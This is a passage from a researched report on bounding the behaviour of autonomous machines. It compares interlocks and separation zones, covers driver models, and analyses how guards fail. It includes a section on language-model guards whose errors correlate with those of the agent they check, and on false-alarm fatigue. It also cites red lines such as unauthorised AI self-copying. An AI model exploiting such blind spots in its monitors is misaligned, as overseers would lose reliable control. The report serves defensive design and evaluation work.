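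People can still be useful safeguards. The pilots on Flight 72 landed an aircraft whose computers had twice pushed its nose down. But a design should count a person as a safeguard only if tests show that people in that job, including slow and tired ones, can do what it requires of them. The machine should keep control, and prepare to stop or switch to its backup, until the person confirms that she is in control. She also needs to know which protections are working. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended at least two controllers on duty at all times, a clear indication when the conflict alert is unavailable, and an audible alarm that continues until someone acknowledges it.

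The same test applies to the manager who approves a purchasing agent's orders. If she sees only a price and an "approve" button forty times a day, her approval does little more than add a name to the audit record. To exercise control, she would need to see what the agent is buying and why, have time to refuse, and be able to cancel an order she approved by mistake.

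## Choosing between a zone and a fixed rule

Fixed rules are the main alternative to a zone. They let engineers decide in advance how a machine should respond when nobody has time to judge the situation. Industrial safety has relied on such rules for decades.

### Fixed rules in practice

The most familiar example is the interlock, a device that stops a machine from running while some condition holds. A microwave oven switches off when someone opens its door. Other rules prescribe a response to an event, such as automatically braking a train that has passed a red signal. Programmers can also write parts of traffic law in this form, such as "if the light is red, stop before the line".

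Functional safety is the discipline of making sure that a protective function works when people need it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable equipment, requires engineers to identify each hazard, define a safety function against it and decide how reliable that function must be. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and for a function in continuous use, level 2 means between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. If a company runs 1,000 robots for 2,000 hours each per year, the fleet accumulates 2 million hours annually, and at the weaker end of level 2 the company should expect about two dangerous failures of that function a year.

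ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers grade a hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily a driver could keep control. The last criterion makes little sense for a car without a driver. The standard covers only harm from malfunctions, such as brakes releasing because of a short circuit. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers failures such as a camera that works as specified but mistakes a white lorry for the sky.

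Functional safety doesn't require fixed rules, because the monitor that enforces a zone can also be a safety function. But simple functions are much easier to verify. A gate switch has two positions, and a technician can test it in a minute by opening the gate while the machine runs. Everyone nearby knows that the machine will stop when the gate opens. If the machine moves with the gate open and hurts someone, investigators know that the interlock failed or somebody bypassed it, and they can usually find out which.

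A fixed rule can work as designed and still cause harm, as the A320's interlock did at Warsaw and the Cruise taxi's prescribed move to the roadside did in San Francisco.

### One robot cell, two designs

Suppose a robot arm moves parts at 1 m/s, and a worker fetches components from a shelf 1.5 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach. Under a fixed rule, a light curtain 3 metres from the arm detects anyone who enters, and the robot stops until they leave. If the worker makes twelve 40-second visits an hour, the robot is stopped for 8 minutes an hour, or 13 per cent of the time, not counting restart time.

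The alternative is speed and separation monitoring. The robot may keep moving with a person nearby as long as it could stop before the two touched. The minimum separation is:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + U

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s the time it takes to stop, and S_s the distance it covers while stopping. U is an allowance for uncertainty in the positions of the person and the robot, and for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them. If the system does not measure the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors.

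With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stop that takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres, and an allowance of 0.2 metres, the calculation is:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot moves while braking | Given | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty | Given | 0.20 |
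| Total | | 1.09 |

In this example, a worker is at a shelf 1.5 metres from a robot, which is far enough away for the robot to carry on at full speed. If she comes closer, the robot can slow down instead of stopping. With the same braking force, halving its speed halves the stopping time and quarters the stopping distance.

| Robot's speed | Required separation |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.12 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.09 m |
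| 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.51 m |
| Barely moving | 0.36 m |

Slowing from 1 to 0.5 m/s reduces the required separation by 0.40 metres, 0.24 of which comes from the person having less time to walk before the robot stops. Designers can also use the formula in reverse, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does, to turn a measured distance into a speed limit. For this robot, the limit is about 0.65 m/s at 0.8 metres, and it must stand still at distances below 0.36 metres.

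The calculated separation depends heavily on the assumed stopping time and distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation of only 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a common industrial arm, moving at up to 5 m/s, leaving out uncertainty about the person's position. This looks too small because it assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 metres, but an arm braking evenly from 5 m/s would travel 0.25 metres in that time. Using that distance would raise the total to about 0.44 metres.

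Many factories use a simpler version with three areas. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes these as green for full speed, yellow for reduced speed and red for a stop. For the arm in the example, green could begin at 1.09 metres and red at 0.69 metres, with a speed of 0.5 m/s between them. The robot would stop in some places where the full formula would let it move slowly, but a technician would have only two boundaries to test.

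Even the full formula can stop a robot needlessly. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that standard monitoring cannot accurately predict how close a person and a robot will come, because it assumes the person walks at a constant speed. Their filter also uses the person's acceleration. They tested two versions of it on a UR10e robot, and the second strayed 63 per cent less from the planned path than the first. This figure compares the two versions with each other, not with standard monitoring.

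The formula first appeared for robots in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots, absorbed most of that specification and put the distance formulas in a binding annex. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that is safe when handing over cushions might be unsafe when carrying a knife.

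### What each design gives up

The separation requirement is also a rule, which a programmer could write as "if the distance is less than S, slow down or move away". The light curtain prescribes one action, while the separation requirement limits the states the robot may be in and allows any action that keeps it within those limits, such as slowing down, retreating, or working on the far side of the cell for a while. The difference is one of degree, since a zone that permits only one action works just like a fixed rule.

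| | Stop whenever someone enters | Keep the separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Covers any visitor, but stopping may be wrong, for example if the arm has trapped someone | Covers new tasks and routes, if the sensors detect the person and the assumed speeds hold |
| Conflicts | Another rule may require the robot to move | People on both sides may leave the robot no permitted movement |
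| Ease of checking | A technician opens the gate or crosses the light curtain | Engineers measure stopping times and sensor errors, and test at many speeds and distances |
| Freedom left to the robot | None once someone enters | Any speed and path that keep the distance |
| Exploitation of the edge | Workers may bypass a sensor that keeps stopping production | A planner that seeks speed will work close to the limit |
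| Accountability | A record of entries and movements usually settles what happened | Investigators must reconstruct positions and speeds, and ask who chose the values |

Neither a zone nor a fixed rule copes with everything its designers failed to foresee. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, written as guidance for the York centre, describes two ways a self-driving car can depart from what its designers intended. Handwritten rules may not cover every situation the car meets, and learned behaviour can fail when the road differs from the training data. A zone partly avoids the first problem because nobody has to list the situations in advance, but it depends on perception, where the second problem is common.

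A zone can fail when someone moves faster than the assumed walking speed. Suppose a person exactly 1.09 metres from the arm runs towards it at 3 m/s while it is moving at 1 m/s. Even if the distance is measured perfectly, she reaches the arm while it is still moving at almost 0.4 m/s. The light curtain would have stopped the robot well before she arrived, because she would have needed a second to cover the 3 metres. The rule's extra distance protects her, but stopping whenever anyone enters reduces production time.

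A zone also has more numbers that someone can alter. If a supervisor under pressure to raise output changed the assumed walking speed from 1.6 to 1.0 m/s, the required separation would fall from 1.09 to 0.85 metres, and nobody in the cell would see any difference. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2:2025 now requires protection against unauthorised changes to settings, and checksums that reveal any changes made. They expect the new measurement and documentation requirements to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, which could discourage companies from using shared workspaces where they don't need them.

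### When rules conflict

Fixed rules conflict most obviously on the road. A car that comes up behind an obstacle too fast to stop may be able to avoid a collision only by crossing a double solid line into an empty lane. If its software contains "never hit anything" and "never cross a double solid line" as absolute rules, the car has no permitted action.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, handled conflicts between rules. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible course of events a violation score, where zero means full compliance. A speed rule might multiply the time spent above 45 km/h by the largest excess, so four seconds above that limit with a peak of 55 km/h would score 40. The designers then rank the rules. With a complete ranking, the car compares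 two trajectories on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ and chooses the one with the lower score. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a line, the car will cross the line when doing so avoids a collision.

A rulebook always gives an answer. If every available trajectory breaks a serious rule, the car takes the least bad one. With a barrier function, the optimisation may have no solution.

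The ranking can also be incomplete, which Censi and colleagues consider an advantage. In one of their examples, a car has four ways of dealing with an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Passes too close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (shortest) | Yes | No | Yes |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | No |
| d (longest) | No | Yes | No |

The rulebook ranks avoiding a blocked path first and keeping the path short last. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come in between, with no ranking between them. Path *a* is worse than all the others, and *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter. But the rulebook does not settle whether *b* or *c* is better, so the developer may choose. The incomplete rulebook in effect gives the developer a zone, even though it consists entirely of rules. A regulator could later settle the choice by ranking lane-keeping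 above clearance, which would favour *b*, or the reverse, which would favour *c*. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set the priorities after public debate and leave developers to resolve whatever remains open.

A serious weakness of strict ranking is that the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. In another of their examples, avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic, which seems right. But suppose it must either scrape a parked car at walking pace, which would be its fault, or hit a pedestrian who has stepped out without looking. Under the same ranking, the car would hit the pedestrian. Designers who foresee this problem can prevent it by ranking injury to people above fault.

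Later work has concentrated on making individual traffic rules precise. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into a formal language of the kind used to build shields. Their rule on following distance makes an exception for a short period after another car cuts in. Without this exception, a careful driver would break the rule every time that happened. Such exceptions prevent many conflicts, but when two precise rules still conflict, somebody has to rank them.

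### Testing the driver models in UN Regulation 157

Some requirements are too general for a computer to check as written. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids the car to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation supplies two mathematical models of a driver to make "preventable" testable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models distinguish situations in which the system is expected to avoid an accident from those in which it can only make one less severe. Researchers often test Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) alongside these models, but it is not one of the two in the regulation.

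The regulation's first model, which it calls a "competent and careful" driver, uses fixed triggers. When another car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to respond. The driver then brakes at about 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds.

The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its settings, which include a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the model starts braking gently when the gap is about 75 metres and reaches 4 m/s² at about 35 metres.

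The regulation also has a simpler test for cars that cut in, with a formula given in slides published by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving. Once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than 0.35 plus the closing speed in m/s divided by 12. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

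In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran driver models through scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. The models were based on this simple test, on the regulation's two models and on RSS. The scenarios included 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (where the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases of hard braking by the car ahead. The recordings contained no crashes or near-crashes, so they ran each scenario ten times with the following car starting between 2 and 0.2 seconds behind.

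| Model | Collisions in 3,620 cut-in runs | In 8,190 cut-out runs | In 4,820 braking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple time-to-collision test | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Competent and careful driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

The models differ most when the car ahead brakes. Two cars travelling 10 metres apart at 30 m/s have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing. The two models that react only to a low time to collision therefore do nothing until the front car has already slowed. The other two classify the short gap itself as dangerous. This is good evidence, at least in this situation, for setting limits on the state of the traffic rather than waiting for a trigger.

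The counts do not measure how often any of the models would crash in real traffic, because many runs started with the cars unrealistically close together. De Gelder and Op den Camp also state that they wanted to test whether simplified versions of the scenarios gave the same results as the recordings, not to evaluate the models. The results often differed. When the car ahead braked, the regulation's simplified version missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded movements.

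Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, used real emergencies instead. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked to avoid it. They replaced the driver's response in the simulation with each model's. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

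The "competent and careful" model avoided 21 of those 24 crashes. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, typically by half a second. In the three events where it crashed, the other car had moved sideways quickly, and the model does not react faster when a situation is more urgent. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided all 24 crashes. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them, and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

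A model that reacts too late can classify a crash as unpreventable when an ordinary driver would have avoided it, so an unsafe system might be approved. A model that reacts too early sets an approval standard that a careful human could not meet. That standard may be reasonable for a machine, but a car that brakes whenever a neighbouring car drifts slightly would annoy its passengers and could surprise the driver behind.

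The comparison favoured the human drivers because it included only events in which they had avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing future models on crashes as well. Their result conflicts with *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025), which describes the "competent and careful" driver as overly cautious and prone to brake early. Olleja and colleagues' finding deserves more weight for abrupt cut-ins, because they compared braking times with those of real drivers in emergencies, while the 2025 study promotes a model of its own. Better benchmarks may come from BERTHA, a European research project. In August 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reported that the project had developed new models meant to represent the variety of human driving.

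### When deciding in advance pays

Lawyers would call "competent and careful" a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide before anyone acts, while under a standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive.

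A rule costs more to create, because somebody has to investigate the question properly, but each later case is cheaper to settle. If F is the extra cost of creating the rule, *r* the cost of applying it to one case and *s* the cost of judging one case under a standard, a rule is cheaper when the number of cases *n* satisfies:

n > F ÷ (s − r)

If the investigation costs £1,000,000, applying the rule costs £10 and judging a case under the standard costs £500, the rule becomes cheaper overall after about 2,040 cases. Kaplow also counted what people spend on finding out what the law requires, and how far they adjust their behaviour as a result. Both factors usually favour rules when the same situation recurs often. When situations are rare and differ from one another, most of the work of deciding in advance is wasted.

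Kaplow's distinction differs from the one between a fixed rule and a zone. The separation formula is a rule in his sense because engineers set every value before the robot moves. He treated complexity separately, and a rule can contain as many terms and exceptions as the people writing it have the resources to work out. A zone is often a complex rule of this kind.

Software needs a definite instruction before it acts. If the law gives a manufacturer only a standard, the manufacturer has to turn it into numbers, and a court may later disagree with those numbers. Kaplow's analysis suggests that public bodies should set the numbers that are used constantly, such as following distances, which a fleet of cars applies millions of times a day. For a rare event, such as a mattress falling from a bridge onto a flooded road, a general duty and a later judgement will probably work better than a special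 rule.

The revision of ISO 10218-2 fits this pattern fairly well. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition sets binding minimum reliability levels for particular safety functions that recur across robot cells, but changes the table of methods for verifying an installation from binding to advisory. The company that installs the cell must still verify it, but has more freedom to choose how.

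### Red lines

Some proposals for governing AI set only prohibitions. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, discusses limits that AI systems must never cross, whatever a user asks for. Its examples include an AI copying itself without authorisation, breaking into computer systems or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The list is deliberately incomplete, and *AI red lines* does not claim that everything outside it is desirable.

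Red lines therefore define a zone by listing what is forbidden, so a system may do anything the list omits, even by oversight. The delivery robot, by contrast, may drive only where its designers specified, which rules out any place they forgot to include. Red lines leave a general-purpose system far more freedom, which is useful when nobody can list all the tasks it might perform, but other controls then have to deal with ordinary harms.

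According to the World Economic Forum's paper, a red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. The paper acknowledges that several of its examples don't meet this standard. Whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows, and countries define defamation differently. A ban on breaking into computers is also complicated, because a company may hire an agent to attack its own systems and find their weaknesses. The same attack would be a crime without the owner's permission. An enforceable rule therefore has to refer to authorisation, and the agent or its guardrail needs information about who gave it and which machines it covers.

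For severe harms, the authors argue that punishing violations afterwards may not be enough. They want developers to demonstrate compliance before release and to build in safeguards in case the demonstration is wrong. In Kaplow's terms, this is a strong case for deciding in advance even though violations may be rare, because one violation could do more damage than any later judgement could repair.

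### Choosing and combining

A fixed rule is the better choice if one response is right almost every time the condition occurs, the condition is easy to detect and a needless response does little harm. If people enter a robot cell twice a shift for five minutes each time, stopping the robot takes up about 2 per cent of an eight-hour shift. A gate switch is probably worth that lost time, since separation monitoring would require extra sensors, measurements and tests.

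A zone is better than a fixed rule when situations vary, stopping is expensive or dangerous, and engineers can measure the state and predict how it will change. The busy cell with the shelf meets these conditions. If engineers cannot measure the state reliably, a zone offers little protection, however well they calculate it. Keeping people and machines apart is then safer.

Many systems need both a zone and fixed rules. Designers can use fixed prohibitions for acts that are almost never right, a zone for ordinary operation, and a prescribed fallback if the zone's measurements fail. In the busy cell, the separation distance would apply while the worker is at the shelf. The robot would stop if a sensor lost track of her, and an interlock would keep it off during maintenance, when someone's head may be within the arm's reach. The purchasing agent could have a card that declines anything over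 £500 and choose freely among suitable chairs within that limit.

To avoid a conflict like the one at Überlingen, designers should decide in advance which control takes priority in every pair that can act at once. They also need to check that the fallback works from every state the zone permits. For example, if worn brakes lengthen the arm's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, its stopping distance rises to 0.2 metres and the required separation rises from 1.09 to 1.30 metres. Until someone updates the zone, the emergency stop will come too late for a person walking towards the arm from 1.09 metres away, unless the uncertainty allowance covers the difference.

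## Showing that the boundary holds

Showing that a boundary holds requires different evidence for each of three claims: the boundary is in the right place, the mechanism enforces it, and the measurements behind it are accurate. For example, a robot arm with worn brakes needs more distance to stop, but it logs no violation because its controller still applies the separation distance set before the brakes wore down.

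The delivery robot's outer line is 1.6 metres from the wall, and the kerb is at 2.0 metres. Engineers need to show that the 0.4-metre gap is enough to cover slips and delays, that the software never picks a move that could carry the robot past 1.6 metres, and that the distance sensor is accurate. If someone knocks the sensor and it starts to read half a metre too low, the robot will record 1.6 metres when its wheels are at 2.1, and it will drop off the kerb without logging a breach. Qantas Flight 72 had the same kind of fault. If engineers are 99 per cent sure of each claim and their doubts are unrelated, they can be only about 97 per cent sure of all three.

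### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal proof covers every case in a mathematical model, including cases that no tester would think of. But Hawkins and colleagues warn that the proven property may not capture what the safety requirement meant, and that the model may differ from the real machine and its surroundings. They advise using proofs for autonomous systems cautiously and alongside testing.

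Field tests use the real machine but cannot cover every situation. Simulation can cover many more, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage, but engineers have to show that the simulator resembles the world. They can narrow the gap between the two by connecting real components, such as a camera, to the simulation. If the simulator is itself a learned model, its value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of such models.

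Monitoring in service covers real conditions for as long as the machine runs. It can reveal a misplaced boundary or a drifting sensor that earlier tests missed, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

| | Is the line in the right place? | Does the mechanism enforce it? | Are the measurements true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Only if the assumptions about harm are right | Yes, for the system as modelled | Only if real errors stay within the assumed range |
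| Simulation | Shows the effect of moving the line, if the simulator is realistic | Covers many cases, including dangerous ones | Shows the effect of sensor faults that engineers think to include |
| Field testing | Reveals common harms, rarely the rare ones | Tests real equipment in a limited number of cases | Allows comparison with a separate, more accurate instrument |
| Monitoring | Reveals harm inside the line and needless interventions | Records breaches that the sensors can detect | Reveals drift and disagreement between sensors |

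Measurement is often the hardest of the three. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. If the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot cannot tell when it has left its permitted conditions. Sometimes a system can measure something else instead. A car with a limit on rainfall could use the point at which its automatic wipers switch to high speed, provided that this happens before the rain reaches the limit. A drone that is allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, could apply a simpler and stricter limit of 12 km/h.

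Engineers following their manual examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching from outside, and re-entering. In each, the system might recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it, report one that is not there, or keep an old reading too long. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary. Because of gaps in its training data, a system for finding tumours in scans might be valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. Testing it on 50-year-olds would not show how it handles the edges at 45 and 65.

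### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the tests would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure.

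| Record without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 test points, as in the VISTA flights | About 19% per test point (exact formula) |
| 300 trials | 1% per trial |
| 1,670 automatic pull-ups, as in the F-16 tests | About 0.18% per pull-up |
| 3 million hours | 1 in a million hours |

Supporting a claim of one failure in a million hours takes about three million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to accumulate them. Showing that driverless cars meet the target set by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, one fatality in a billion hours, would take 10,000 cars driving day and night about 34 years. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours operated, so the million-hour claim would then need 4.7 million hours.

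Hours of operation are evidence that the boundary holds only if they resemble the conditions in the claim. A thousand trips down the same dry street provide evidence closer to that of one trial than of a thousand independent trials. A software update also makes past results weaker evidence about the current system, which is a problem for a system that keeps learning because its behaviour can keep changing.

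A guard can shorten the testing considerably. Suppose a controller would take the machine out of the zone no more than once in 1,000 hours without a guard, and the guard fails to prevent this no more than once in 1,000 times. With both in place, the machine would leave the zone no more than about once in a million hours. Engineers could establish the first figure with 95 per cent confidence by running the controller for 3,000 hours without needing the guard, and the second by recording 3,000 interventions without a failure. They would then have at least 90 per cent confidence that both figures hold. However, multiplying the two rates works only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the controller does than at other times.

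### When two guards fail together

Suppose two guards each miss 1 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose a tenth of each guard's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as fog in front of two cameras:

shared misses + coincidental misses = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

This common-mode failure makes the pair's failure rate about 11 times what it would be if the guards failed independently. Adding a third guard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would still let 0.1 per cent through. The money would be better spent on a guard that works in fog.

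The central example in York's white paper on guardrails is a language model guarded by the same model. If the purchasing agent misreads a supplier's terms, a second copy that reads the same page may well misread them too. Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake in 2 per cent of its orders, and the guard misses 5 per cent of harmful orders in a general test. If the errors were independent, 0.1 per cent of all orders would be harmful and get past the guard. But if the guard misses 60 per cent of this agent's harmful mistakes, 1.2 per cent of all orders will be harmful and get past it. The firm should therefore test the guard on the agent's own mistakes, since a general collection of bad orders may contain few of the mistakes that both the agent and the guard overlook.

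Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

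These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often a guard would miss another model's errors. In a further test, closer to the guard's task, Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others. The marking model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

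*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and measured how often they failed together. All 15 answered wrongly on 1.6 per cent of the questions. If each model had been right only half the time, and independently of the others, this would have happened on about 0.003 per cent. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5. A guard made of several models could instead block an action if any one of them objects, which would catch more harm but also stop more acceptable actions.

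*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but takes that range from other research. Some of the correlation may also reflect events that nobody could have predicted, but the figures still give a sense of scale. If two guards each miss 1 per cent of cases, and their misses have correlation *r*, the rate at which both miss the same case is 0.01² + *r* × 0.01 × 0.99.

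| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both guards miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% |
| 0.77 | 0.77% |

At a correlation of 0.77, the second guard removes less than a quarter of the misses left by the first. No one has shown that guards are this highly correlated, but the studies are good reason to measure independence rather than assume it. Guards that work in different ways are safer. For example, the £500 payment card declines payment for a desk above its limit even if both models have misunderstood the web page.

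### When most alarms are false

Like a classifier that screens for rare forbidden requests, any guard that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it intervenes. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but also stops 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million actions:

| | Guard intervenes | Guard does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
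| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 interventions, about 1 per cent, are justified. Catching the one harmful action the guard missed would hardly change this proportion. For half of the interventions to be justified, the guard's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

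A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of the 10,098 alarms needs 84 hours and has to dismiss about a hundred false alarms for every real one. People in this position tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully, or turn the guard off. An F-16 pilot expected the same reaction to needless pull-ups by Auto GCAS. If the reviewer also dismisses half of the real alarms, only about 50 of the 100 harmful actions are stopped, even though the guard catches 99 per cent of them.

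A second, independent check on each alarm can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first, about 100 false alarms and 98 real ones remain, so roughly half of the alarms a person reviews are now real. The second check also misses one more harmful action. But false alarms can share causes, just as misses can. If both checks react to the word "kill" in a programmer's request to kill a frozen process, the second check won't remove that false alarm.

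### Ranking the controls

Since adding more guards has limits, it matters which controls engineers choose first. The York white paper's hierarchy of controls has five steps. The familiar workplace safety version starts with removing the hazard and ends with protecting the people exposed to it. Engineers could apply the hierarchy to the delivery robot and the purchasing agent as follows.

| Step | Delivery robot | Purchasing agent |
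|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Deliver to lockers, so that the robot never uses the narrow pavement | Give the agent no access to the payroll database |
| Substitute something safer | Use a lighter, slower robot | Replace free choice of supplier with a fixed order form |
| Add engineering controls | Fit a kerb sensor and a speed governor | Issue a card that declines anything over £500 |
| Add administrative controls | Train a remote operator to stop the robot | Have a manager approve orders above £300 |
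| Protect the people exposed | Give depot staff safety shoes | No close equivalent |

The steps are in this order because the upper ones depend less on everyone behaving correctly every day. A locker, for example, protects pedestrians on the narrow pavement even if the operator is asleep.

Changes to the model itself, such as retraining, have no obvious place in this ranking. Hawkins and colleagues at York doubt that human control should rank above such changes. They point out that people who rarely have to intervene lose practice, and that the cases requiring them tend to be the difficult ones. They add that an operator who does not understand what a machine is doing may override it when it is behaving safely, and make matters worse. However, an engineer can rarely prove that retraining has removed a fault. The better order probably depends on the hazard. A manager can refuse an odd payment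 before any money moves, whereas safe drug dosing depends more on the model's own accuracy.

Engineers also combine steps into layers of protection. Suppose the robot drifts dangerously towards the kerb 1,000 times a year, its kerb sensor misses 1 per cent of these cases, and the remote operator catches half of what the sensor misses. The robot would then leave the pavement five times a year. But if the sensor's misses all happen in heavy rain, when the operator's video is useless too, it would leave the pavement ten times a year, because the operator would prevent nothing despite still appearing as a layer on the diagram.

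### What a safety case has to argue

A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Three current documents set out what the argument needs when the system is autonomous.

The York manual, SACE, is the most detailed about boundaries. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly to revise the part on verification. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes SACE's eight phases, which run from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. The safety argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, then splits into two parts. One part covers operation inside the operational design domain, where engineers must show that their hazard analysis is sufficient and that the built system meets the specification drawn from it.

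The case also has to show that the system recognises the edge of its domain, hands over control safely, and remains safe beyond that edge. One of the manual's examples is a ship that steers itself only where a channel is wide enough. It could keep control after the channel becomes too narrow, or hand over in open water when the crew is not ready. A case that covers only normal operation would miss both dangers.

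UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added driverless lorries. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the safety case covers the vehicle and the infrastructure, services and support processes on which safety depends. A robotaxi company that relies on a remote map server would therefore have to include the server. According to the standard, its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of things to consider.

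ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, applies to runtime assurance, mainly on uncrewed aircraft. ASTM still lists it as the active edition. Its parts correspond closely to the three claims about a boundary:

- **The line:** designers set "predefined bounds", and any violation counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The monitor acts at a separate threshold derived from these bounds.
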